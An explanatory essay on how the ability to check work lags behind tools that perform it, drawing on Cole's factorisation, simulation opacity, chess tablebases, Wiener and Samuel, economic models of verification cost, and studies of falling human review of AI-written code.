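# Technology that outpaces human checking: the historical record and what it means for professional oversight

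## Performing, verifying and understanding a piece of work

People have used tools for mental work for centuries. Navigators relied on printed tables, engineers on slide rules and later on computer programs, and lawyers, doctors and programmers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft contracts, read scans and write code. Anyone who acts on such work needs some assurance that it is right, and for most of that history another trained person could provide it by reading the work through or doing it again. This arrangement breaks down when a tool produces more than anyone can read, or does something no person could do. A common view is that the ability to do the work arrives first and the ability to check it arrives later, if at all.

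In everyday speech, "checking" can mean several different activities. *Performing* a piece of work means producing the result, such as a calculation, design, diagnosis, proof or program. *Verification* means establishing by some test that the result is correct, whether or not the tester could have produced it. *Understanding* means being able to say why the result is correct and to apply the same reasoning to other problems. A teacher who marks a pupil's long division can do all three at once without noticing the difference, but with harder work a person may be able to do one without the others.

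### Cole's factorisation

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2^n − 1 that he took to be prime, meaning that nothing divides them except themselves and 1. The list included 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mersenne was wrong about it. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online reference on prime numbers, the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but he did so without finding any of its factors. Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician, found them in 1903:

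2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes a long search that began with some two dozen "quadratic remainders", numbers that a square can leave as its remainder on division by 2^67 − 1. Each rules out about half of all candidate factors, so twenty-four can cut sixteen million candidates to one or two. Cole sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers this way and found no factor. He then used the fact that a product of two odd numbers is also a difference of two squares, x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and looked for x instead. The remainders restricted x to certain series, one of which was 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and further sifting left k = 287. That gives x = 381,015,982,504, and the factors follow. Popular accounts add that the work took "three years of Sundays" and that Cole presented it to the American Mathematical Society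 without saying a word. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces both details to a single writer, Eric Temple Bell, whose stories historians tend to distrust.

Checking the answer takes one multiplication, of a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one. A patient schoolchild can do it on paper without understanding any of this, including what a quadratic remainder is.

Cole's paper records that Lucas had announced two numbers as composite, 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1, and that Lucas's method does not yield factors. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1, but 2^89 − 1 is prime, and Corry lists it as such. The two announcements looked alike on the page, so a reader had to do a long calculation to know which to believe.

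Checking a pair of factors still takes one multiplication, but the work put into finding them has since grown enormously. Corry reports that in 1997 Samuel Wagstaff's team at Purdue University used about 100,000 computer hours to split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits.

Whether the multiplication is enough to verify the result depends on the *specification*, the exact statement of what a result has to achieve, against which someone checks it. If the specification asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2^67 − 1, the multiplication is enough. If it asks for the *prime* factors, somebody must also show that neither number splits further, which for the larger one means ruling out every prime divisor up to about 873,000. Cole's unsuccessful search for divisors among the first sixteen million numbers would cover that, but a reader who relies on it must again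 trust someone else's long calculation.

The multiplication shows that the two sides agree, but it doesn't explain why the number splits there and nowhere else. This lack of explanation bothered some of the leading number theorists of the time a good deal. Corry quotes David Hilbert, who wanted proofs that one could complete "not by calculations but purely by ideas".

### Simulations and epistemic opacity

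A long computer simulation has no such short check. Suppose a program forecasts next Tuesday's temperatures and winds by dividing the atmosphere into cells and calculating, minute by minute, how each cell affects its neighbours. Multiplying Cole's factors gives back his number, but no one could show in an afternoon that the finished forecast follows from the physics and the starting measurements. Running the program again would take as much computing as the first run and would repeat any error in the code. The forecast could be compared with Tuesday's actual weather, but by then it would be too late to use.

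The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this condition epistemic opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. His 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, used only this term. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) added a stronger one, calling a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. A colleague's spreadsheet is opaque to me in the weaker sense until I have gone through it. Humphreys argued that most simulations are opaque to every human being in the stronger sense.

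One could object to the word "possibly", since another philosopher, Stöckler, had written that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. Humphreys dismissed this as fantasy, and the arithmetic supports him. A person doing one operation a second would need some 32 million years to complete a run of 10^15 operations. He pointed out that researchers worked through the first versions of some famous models by hand, including Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate, but almost no simulation today is that small. Humphreys also granted that the relation between model and result would become transparent again if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that only a computer can work through now.

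His definition does not specify which elements are relevant. Mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is essential or too trivial to write down, and philosophers have long disputed whether a person must know how an instrument works to trust what it displays. Beisbart (2021), a philosopher at the University of Bern, finds the definition too narrow. He accepts that simulations contain more computations than anyone can check by hand, but argues that this is only part of their opacity, which he explains as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding.

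An opaque process can still produce a result that people can verify. Nobody followed Wagstaff's 100,000 hours of computing step by step, and checking the result did not require it.

### Volume, length and difficulty

A tool can exceed the people who check it in volume, in length or in difficulty.

*Volume* means there are more items than anyone can read. If a program decided a million insurance claims, a clerk could judge any one of them in five minutes, but judging them all would take that clerk more than forty years of full-time work.

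*Length* means that a single item is too long for a person to follow. The weather simulation is an example, as are some computer-generated proofs. A person could check any one step, since each is elementary arithmetic or logic, but the result depends on all of them.

*Difficulty* means that the work contains steps the checker could not have found or cannot judge. A single chess move is about as short as a piece of work can be, but a good player can study one by a strong program for an hour and still not know whether it is brilliant or a mistake.

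The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring more clerks deals with the insurance claims, though it costs money. Extra people help with a long calculation only if they can check its parts separately, and they don't help with the chess move, because a hundred players who can't understand it are no better off than one. Real work often mixes the three problems. Ten thousand lines of code are a lot to read, and a reviewer also has to treat them as one long item, because a line near the top may do harm only in combination with a line near the bottom.

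### Chess engines and tablebases

Verifying a result and understanding it are more clearly separate in chess than in most fields. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that it plays at a superhuman level. People can know this without an expert approving its moves, because its opponents lose and anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate.

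Explaining the moves is harder. That study searched AlphaZero's neural network, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, for concepts that human players use. It found some surprisingly complex ones, but described its results as "far from a complete understanding" of the system. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, one that plays at grandmaster level. The accuracy with which human concepts such as control of the centre could be identified reached 85 per cent in the network's early layers, but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent for a yes-or-no concept that is present in half of all positions.

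Experts can recover part of what such a machine has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. Before studying AlphaZero's play, the grandmasters chose its move in 0 to 38 per cent of the positions, depending on the player. Afterwards they chose it in 42 to 58 per cent. Four players is a small group, and a player can choose the same move without understanding the reason for it, but the improvement is encouraging. It is also encouraging that people could tell from AlphaZero's games that it was worth learning from long before anyone could say what there was to learn.

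Winning games shows that a player is strong, but not that each move is good, since a strong engine can blunder and still win. For positions with few pieces, individual moves can be checked against an endgame tablebase, a database of every possible position with up to a certain number of pieces. It records whether each position is won, lost or drawn with perfect play, and how far it is from the end. A program builds the tablebase backwards from all the checkmates. It marks the positions from which a player can deliver checkmate, then those in which the opponent cannot prevent that, and continues until it finds no new ones. The remaining positions are draws. The tables for seven pieces hold more than 423 trillion positions.

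No person can read 423 trillion entries, but each entry has a simple relation to its neighbours. If the table marks a position as a win in nine half-moves, there must be a move to a position marked as a loss in eight, and no move to a faster loss. A separate program can test this for every entry. Since the counts must run down to a checkmate on the board, a false win would create an inconsistency somewhere in the table. Although its volume and length put it beyond human reach, the tablebase is among the best-verified bodies of knowledge about any game.

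Understanding has not kept up. The longest forced win with six pieces, in a position Lewis Stiller published in 1991, takes 262 moves, and by 2012 the seven-piece tables had revealed a forced mate in 549, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one of Stiller's wins and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner. The tables have also overturned expert beliefs. Analysts had thought since 1851 that a lone knight in the right defensive position could hold out against two bishops, but the tables show that the bishops generally win.

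Even here, the specification can mislead people. Some tablebases ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Such a table can mark a position as won, correctly by its own specification, when a tournament player would only get a draw.

### When success in use is enough

Playing games is a good way to check a chess engine, for reasons that do not hold in every field. A game ends within hours, and the rules determine the result. The engine can play thousands of games, so luck averages out, and a loss harms nobody. Future games will also resemble past ones. Schut and colleagues note that ideas in chess are easier to validate than ideas in science or medicine. A spam filter is fairly close to chess because its mistakes quickly show up in somebody's inbox and most of them do little harm.

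A bridge that has stood for ten years, by contrast, has proved that it can withstand ordinary traffic and weather, but its designer also promised that it would survive loads that come once in a century. A load with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given year has about a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in ten years. When it does occur, it tests the bridge while people are on it.

The outcome of taking a drug can be hard to interpret. Patients recover or get worse for many reasons, so a single recovery proves little, and some harms take years to appear. Even a careful trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. Success in use does eventually become good evidence, for drugs as for bridges, but it comes too late for the people who first have to decide whether to rely on them,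 so those people need some other form of verification.

### Review, and the claim about checking

Many professions rely instead on *review*, in which someone reads a result and accepts or rejects it. Review may or may not amount to verification. A footnote in Cole's paper shows the difference. A mathematician named Seelhoff had published a proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime. Cole reviewed the proof and judged it "hardly satisfactory". He then verified the result by working out his own sequence of remainders, which established that the number is prime. If he had stopped after reading, he would have known that the proof was weak but not whether the number was prime. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and accept something unsound. A manager who signs off ten thousand lines of code after an hour's reading has spent an average of about a third of a second on each line.

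These terms let us state the claim about checking exactly: *as tools take on more and harder mental work, they come into use before anyone has a working way to verify their results, so for a time people rely on results that nobody has verified.* A failure of understanding alone does not support this claim. Nobody can explain a 549-move mate in the chess tablebase, but checking did not fall behind there, because the tablebase's entries can be tested as mechanically as they were produced. A signature counts against the claim only if the review behind it tested something.

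Practitioners make the claim about their own work in 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, a report from a Fortune technology conference, wrote that AI is performing more and more tasks, "outpacing the ability of humans to verify all the work". Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, told the conference that one ends up with "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable". These are the impressions of people who build and sell such systems, and no measurements accompany them. Stewart's complaint was that there is too much code to check, and he did not claim that it is too clever for a programmer to judge. He thought software was about a year ahead of other industries in meeting the problem. Software teams had stopped expecting a person to review ten thousand lines of code and were working out how to have AI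 agents imitate checking procedures that safety-critical industries developed decades ago for human workers.

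## The argument that checking falls behind

Gregor Stewart's complaint about having too much code to audit describes one industry at one moment. The wider claim, that checking falls behind whenever tools take on mental work, rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools raise output faster than people can raise their capacity to check it.
2. Sound checking depends on people.
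3. People use the work before anyone has checked it.
4. Unchecked work therefore accumulates.

The argument needs all three premises. If machines could check the work soundly, the limits of human capacity would not matter. A firm rule against using unchecked work would create a queue, which is slow and expensive but exposes no one to unverified results. When all three premises hold, the result is a *verification lag*, the time between a technology coming into use and the arrival of a working method of checking it.

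### Ogburn, Wiener and Samuel

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea of a lag its classic form in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and habits by which people adapt to it. When material culture changes first, the rest no longer fits, and he called the interval before it catches up a *cultural lag*. In one of his examples, American factories had filled with dangerous machinery by about 1870, but states did not begin to pass laws compensating injured workers until around 1910. Ogburn's theory covers institutions in general, not just checking, and he expected lags to close in time.

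The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, worried that machines could act too fast for people to correct them in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand every machine they build "sooner or later", but a fast machine can finish its task long before then, so criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He also argued that the ability to stop a machine is useful only if the operator knows when to stop it. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

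Wiener's main example of a machine that had surpassed its maker was a checkers (draughts) program at IBM, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are those of its programmer or follow from them.

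Samuel's answer is about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener's warning is mostly about timing. The bottle factory has no aims of its own and does exactly what its owner specified, but it still ruins him because he finds out too late. One can therefore accept Samuel's whole answer and still share Wiener's worry. Wiener gave no evidence, however, of how often people do find out too late. Samuel remained unpersuaded. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his later comments on another of Wiener's papers, he called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession", while noting that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to be human ones.

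### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Economists have since restated the argument in terms of cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a race between two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could do most human mental work.) The *cost to automate* a task, written c_A, falls as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge grows. The *cost to verify*, c_H, is what it takes a person to establish that the machine did the task properly. Human attention sets a limit to how far this can fall, and so does the wait before the world shows whether a decision was right. If c_A falls quickly and c_H hardly falls at all, the range of tasks that machines can do cheaply grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference the *measurability gap*. They sort tasks by both costs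 into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A two-line email drafted by a machine belongs in the safe zone because a person can easily check it. A year of automated purchasing decisions is probably in the runaway zone, since their effects are hard to check when they also depend on what competitors and customers did in the meantime.

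The model also implies that people may use work before checking it because doing so can be more profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job is worth $100 to a firm and an AI agent does it for $1. One job in 50 contains an error that causes $5,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $1,000 and other people bear the rest. A check costs $60 and catches every error. With the check, the firm makes 100 − 1 − 60 = $39 a job. Without it, the firm's expected share of the damage is $20 a job, so it makes 100 − 1 − 20 = $79. But the expected damage to everyone is $100 a job, which leaves society $1 worse off than if nobody had done the job. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would make more by checking. So whether people use unchecked work depends on who pays for mistakes as well as on how fast the tools are.

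The widening gap is a model's prediction, not a measurement. It follows from assumptions about how the two costs change, and the assumption about checking is the weaker one. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, gives the strongest version of that assumption, describing the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology". Biology may fix how fast a person reads, but the time needed to check a result also depends on the form in which it arrives. Two factors of 2^67 − 1 are quick to check, but Lucas's announcement that factors exist, which did not name them, was not. Catalini and colleagues also urge companies to invest in tools that make machine work easier to inspect, which would be pointless if the cost of checking could not fall.

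They also observe that the first AI products to succeed were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. This limits how far the argument reaches. If people tend to adopt a tool first where its output is easy to check, checking may mostly keep up in a technology's early years and start to fall behind when people extend it to longer and riskier tasks.

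### Decisions generated and decisions verified

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare rates rather than costs. G is the number of decisions needing approval that a system generates in a given time, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. If G is no greater than H, a reviewer can examine every decision. When G exceeds H by more than some factor τ, the reviewer has too little time to work out what each decision does and how it might fail. Approval then becomes a ritual, in which the reviewer signs because the automated tests passed. The vacuum in the title refers to this situation, where people in the organisation have the authority to approve a decision but none of them has the capacity to understand it.

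Romanchuk and Bondar hold that their argument works without measuring τ, because for any fixed H some value of G is large enough to pass the threshold. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that any particular organisation has passed the threshold. The argument also requires that every decision needs its own approval, that nobody may take responsibility for decisions in batches, and that the organisation prizes speed over depth of checking. They apply it only to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as making a payment or releasing software to customers.

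Their definition of H also assumes that sound checking depends on people, which the argument needs to show. They count verification as meaningful only if the verifier understands the change. By that standard, a schoolchild who multiplies Cole's two factors has verified nothing, although the multiplication does establish that they are factors.

### A reviewer with time for 40 items

Neither model quantifies the harm from a shortfall in checking, but a small example gives a sense of its scale. A reviewer who takes 12 minutes per item can check 40 in an eight-hour day. Suppose that 2 per cent of items are defective and that a full review catches 80 per cent of the defects in the items reviewed. When 40 items arrive each day, they contain 0.8 defects on average, of which the reviewer catches 0.64 and misses 0.16.

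A new tool now raises arrivals to 400 items a day, 8 of them defective. If the reviewer picks 40 at random, they still contain 0.8 defects on average, and the reviewer catches 0.64. The other 7.36 get through, 46 times as many as before.

The reviewer still checks as many items a day as before and finds as many defects, so neither the reviewer nor a manager who judged quality by the reviewer's log would see a difference.

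The reviewer could instead spread the day across all 400 items, at 72 seconds each. That beats random checking if a 72-second look catches more than 8 per cent of defects, which is plausible for glaring mistakes and doubtful for subtle ones. Hiring nine more reviewers would restore full review, but the ten of them would still miss 1.6 defects a day, ten times the old number, because they would catch the same share of a larger total. To return to 0.16, they would have to catch 98 per cent of defects instead of 80.

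### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on whether output grows faster than people can check it comes from software. Developers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, sets of changes that colleagues can examine before someone merges them into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

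Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These figures cover the 564 developers active in at least three months. Other changes at the company could have contributed to the rise, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate from this comparison is a rise to 1.46 times. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and other methods of calculation give smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

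Reviewers had to deal with all the new work, whatever had caused it. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

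For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People at this company were therefore checking more than before, but output grew much faster. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with no limit on spending on the tools and many new projects, and they warn against treating the gains as typical.

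Open-source projects show a less dramatic pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI projects of 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, much as in early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it had more to do with who submitted the code than with the use of AI. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30 per cent, but only about half of their pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

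Some organisations have stopped requiring human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In the paper's survey, developers who used AI review reported benefits for quality and speed, but they were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. The survey cannot rule out that the teams with the worst backlogs were the ones that turned to AI review, which could hide a benefit.

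### What a flat revert rate shows

Although there was much less human review at He and colleagues' company, the usual signs of worsening software did not appear. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, but this is weak evidence about quality because the review process that decides what gets merged had also changed.

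He and colleagues reasonably count the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since many obvious faults would have produced more reverts. The flat rate is much weaker evidence about subtle faults. Someone has to notice a bad change before it can be reverted, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Faults are also less likely to be noticed when fewer people read the code. Even when programmers do notice a fault, they often repair it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

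The number of reverts can also rise while the revert rate stays steady. Two reverts in 100 changes and six in 300 are the same rate, but in the second case users have run into three times as many bad changes. At this company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, though output rose faster.

A more reassuring possibility is that the lost reviews had never caught much. A colleague who approved a change without comment may have studied it and found nothing wrong, or may only have glanced at the title. If many of the lost reviews were glances, the company lost less checking than the fall from 89 to 68 per cent suggests. Deciding between these explanations would require a different kind of study, such as one in which researchers plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers and the AI programs find.

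### Code that never reaches a user

The premise that people use work before anyone has checked it holds up better in that company than elsewhere. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year would have been using AI privately.

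Developers who adopted tools that complete code as they type made 40 per cent more *commits*, the small saved changes that make up a project. The increase was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. The effect was smaller further along the process, where the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases, finished versions for people to use, rose by 30 per cent. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary of the research, that the estimate for releases excludes agents that work alone because they cannot publish software directly.

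Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages of the work that still need people, including review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number describes how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero they must come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. For illustration, take a single stage that combines code C and human effort E with equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

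output = (½C⁻³ + ½E⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (C) and human effort (E) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by a million raises it to just under 1.26, and more code can't raise it past 1.26 unless people put in more effort.

These results support the premise that output exceeds what people can handle. They also suggest that much of the surplus waits in a queue or is never used, so nobody relies on it. This reading is uncertain because a count of releases doesn't measure their size, and one release today may contain far more unread code than one did in 2022. Besides reviewing code, people also have to decide what is worth building and test whether anybody wants it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They cannot tell whether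 the extra apps are poor or whether customers haven't found them.

Incentives may explain why the findings on GitHub differ from those at He and colleagues' company. The company measured success by merged pull requests, so a change stuck in review didn't count. Many of the developers on GitHub had no such target.

### Verification debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, and several writers have extended the term to checking. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini describes unverified output as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on the use of AI in research, defines *verification debt* more carefully as the checking that somebody still has to do before others can rely on a claim, method or result.

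On their account, a debt arises only when someone relies on something unchecked. A scientist can keep a hundred untested suggestions from an AI system in a notebook without incurring one, provided they are plainly marked as untested. The debt begins when the scientist designs an experiment around a suggestion or uses it as a premise for a further claim. It grows with each step that depends on that suggestion, because an error would spoil more work and the original reasons are harder to reconstruct.

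Their most striking example comes from mathematics. OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, while mathematicians were still working through that long manuscript, the company released more than 700 other manuscripts. Some of these have since been revised or withdrawn. Other mathematicians can ignore the rest until they want to use one, which is when the debt falls due under Celik and Al-Hashimi's definition.

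This definition weakens the conclusion that unchecked work accumulates. In the reviewer example, 360 items a day go unchecked, but on average only about 7 of them are defective. The number of unchecked items in use also doesn't grow forever, because people stop using old work. If an item stays in use for 100 days on average, the number levels off at 360 × 100 = 36,000. A bank that runs the same code for thirty years will build up far more unchecked work than a newspaper whose summaries are out of date by the next morning. The word "debt" can mislead here, because a borrower knows how much he owes, while no one knows which of the 36,000 items are defective.

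When papers take less work to produce, a larger share of them may also be bad. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of writing a scientific paper used to act as a rough filter. Someone who had spent a year on a study probably took it seriously, so readers could treat the paper's existence as some evidence of care. An AI system can now produce a plausible paper with little human work, while checking one takes about as much work as it ever did. In October 2025, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, began requiring survey articles in its computer science section to pass peer review first. Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance, because journals would still receive papers from people willing to use worse systems or to cheat.

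### Cheap checks, mechanical checks and trusted experts

Checking work often takes less time than doing it, and a tool that does the work frees people to check it. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, a person who switches from writing to checking can keep up with ten times their old output. The argument that checking falls behind tends to overlook this switch and treat checking capacity as fixed. At He and colleagues' company, output per developer little more than doubled. Even if reading a change takes half as long as writing it used to, the developers could roughly have kept up by spending their former writing time on review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the rise in output, so the freed time evidently went elsewhere, perhaps into directing the AI tools and starting more changes. The shortfall in review therefore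 seems at least partly due to how people chose to spend their time.

The objection is weaker when checking takes longer than doing the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a short answer from an AI system can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. A chemist with a good program might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but showing that it is safe takes years.

Machines can also do some of the checking, and programs already test chess tablebases and mathematical proofs. In the example of 400 items a day, if an automatic test removes 90 per cent of the defects before the reviewer starts, about 0.8 defects a day remain. With the reviewer still reading 40 items at random, about 0.74 get through. That is less than half of what ten human reviewers would miss without the test.

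It is hard to specify what to test for. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, automatic software tests can show that a program runs and passes them, but not that they are sufficient or that the program does what its owner wanted. People still have to supply the specification. An AI reviewer can look beyond a fixed list of tests, but it may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automatic tests makes matters worse, because busy reviewers see that the tests passed and stop reading the code. That could well happen, though they offer it as reasoning, not as an observation. The harm would also have to outweigh the benefit of the tests, which is large in the example above.

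The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence" raises a different kind of doubt. It discusses a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done or checked the whole experiment alone, because it drew on too many specialities. Each relied on the others, and Hardwig argued that they were right to do so, because a person can have good reason to believe something if an expert has good reasons for it, even without being able to judge those reasons. If he is right, relying on work that one cannot check is normal even among scientists and did not begin with AI.

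Hardwig's argument narrows the claim but does not refute it. Each part of that experiment had been examined by at least one physicist, so the other authors were ultimately trusting someone who knew. Work that I have not checked may still be sound if a competent colleague has checked it. The worrying cases are those in which everyone assumes that somebody else did the checking, and a count of silent approvals cannot distinguish these from the harmless ones.

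### Why disasters make the lag look longer

People who make this argument tend to illustrate it with failures. Wiener cites the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns, and other tales of magic that goes wrong. Murray reports that Catalini's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. A history of technology written from accident reports would have the same bias toward failure, because it would omit bridges that were properly tested and did not fall.

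The bias affects the apparent length of the lag as well as the number of failures, because a technology that goes unchecked for longer has more time to cause a disaster. Suppose a working check arrives after one year for 80 technologies out of 100 and after ten years for the other 20, giving an average lag of 2.8 years. If each technology has a 5 per cent chance of disaster in every year without a check, about 4 of the 80 will have a disaster, and so will about 8 of the 20, since their chance over ten years is about 40 per cent. A historian who studied only these 12 disasters would find an average lag of (4 × 1 + 8 × 10) ÷ 12 = 7 years, two and a half times the true figure. The numbers are invented, but the error will be in the same direction whenever a longer lag means more disasters.

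Hindsight can make the lag look larger than it was. After an accident, investigators often find that a suitable test existed but nobody had used it. That is a serious failure, but it differs from a verification lag, in which the test does not yet exist. Treating the two as the same leads to the conclusion that knowledge of how to check trails behind invention, when the actual problem may have been haste or cost.

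Looking only at disasters could also understate how far checking has fallen behind in fields where errors are small, scattered or slow to appear. A faulty formula that slightly overcharges a million customers may never prompt an inquiry, nor may a medical test that misses one illness in fifty.

To estimate the lag fairly, a historian would have to list technologies before looking at how any of them turned out, then find the date when people began to rely on each one and the date when a working check became available. For some, including the chess tablebases, the two dates would be about the same.

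## Repeating the work independently

Long before they had calculating machines, people could check printed tables of numbers by having someone else redo the sums. *Duplication* means doing the same work twice by separate means and comparing the results. The person comparing them doesn't need to understand the work, and comparing usually takes far less time than calculating. A mismatch shows that at least one attempt is wrong, though it doesn't show which. A match is good evidence that both are right, unless the two attempts would have gone wrong in the same places, in which case it is worth very little.

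### Human computers

In the eighteenth century a "computer" was a person who did calculations. The British government hired computers to prepare the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of astronomical tables that navigators used to find their longitude from the position of the moon. *Tabulating the heavens* (Croarken, 2003) describes the small network of computers that the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, set up in 1765. They worked at home in different parts of England. There were 35 of them up to 1811, according to *Mary Edwards* (Croarken, 2003), an article about the only woman among them. Other people, known as comparers, oversaw their work (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac*).

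A comparer can find slips by checking two sets of figures for the same table against each other, without redoing the sums. Suppose each computer makes one slip in every 100 entries. In a table of 1,000 entries, two computers who work separately will disagree about 20 times, and the comparer can have those entries rechecked. If one copies from the other, they will agree on every entry and the original's ten or so slips will be printed. A comparer cannot watch people who work at home, but perfect agreement suggests copying. At these error rates, the chance that two honest computers would agree on all 1,000 entries is about one in 500 million, so perfect agreement should worry the comparer more than a few mismatches.

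Published tables could also agree because one was copied from another. The mathematician Charles Babbage published a well-known set of logarithms that he had copied from an existing set and corrected. If an entry was the same in both books, that mostly showed that Babbage had copied it accurately.

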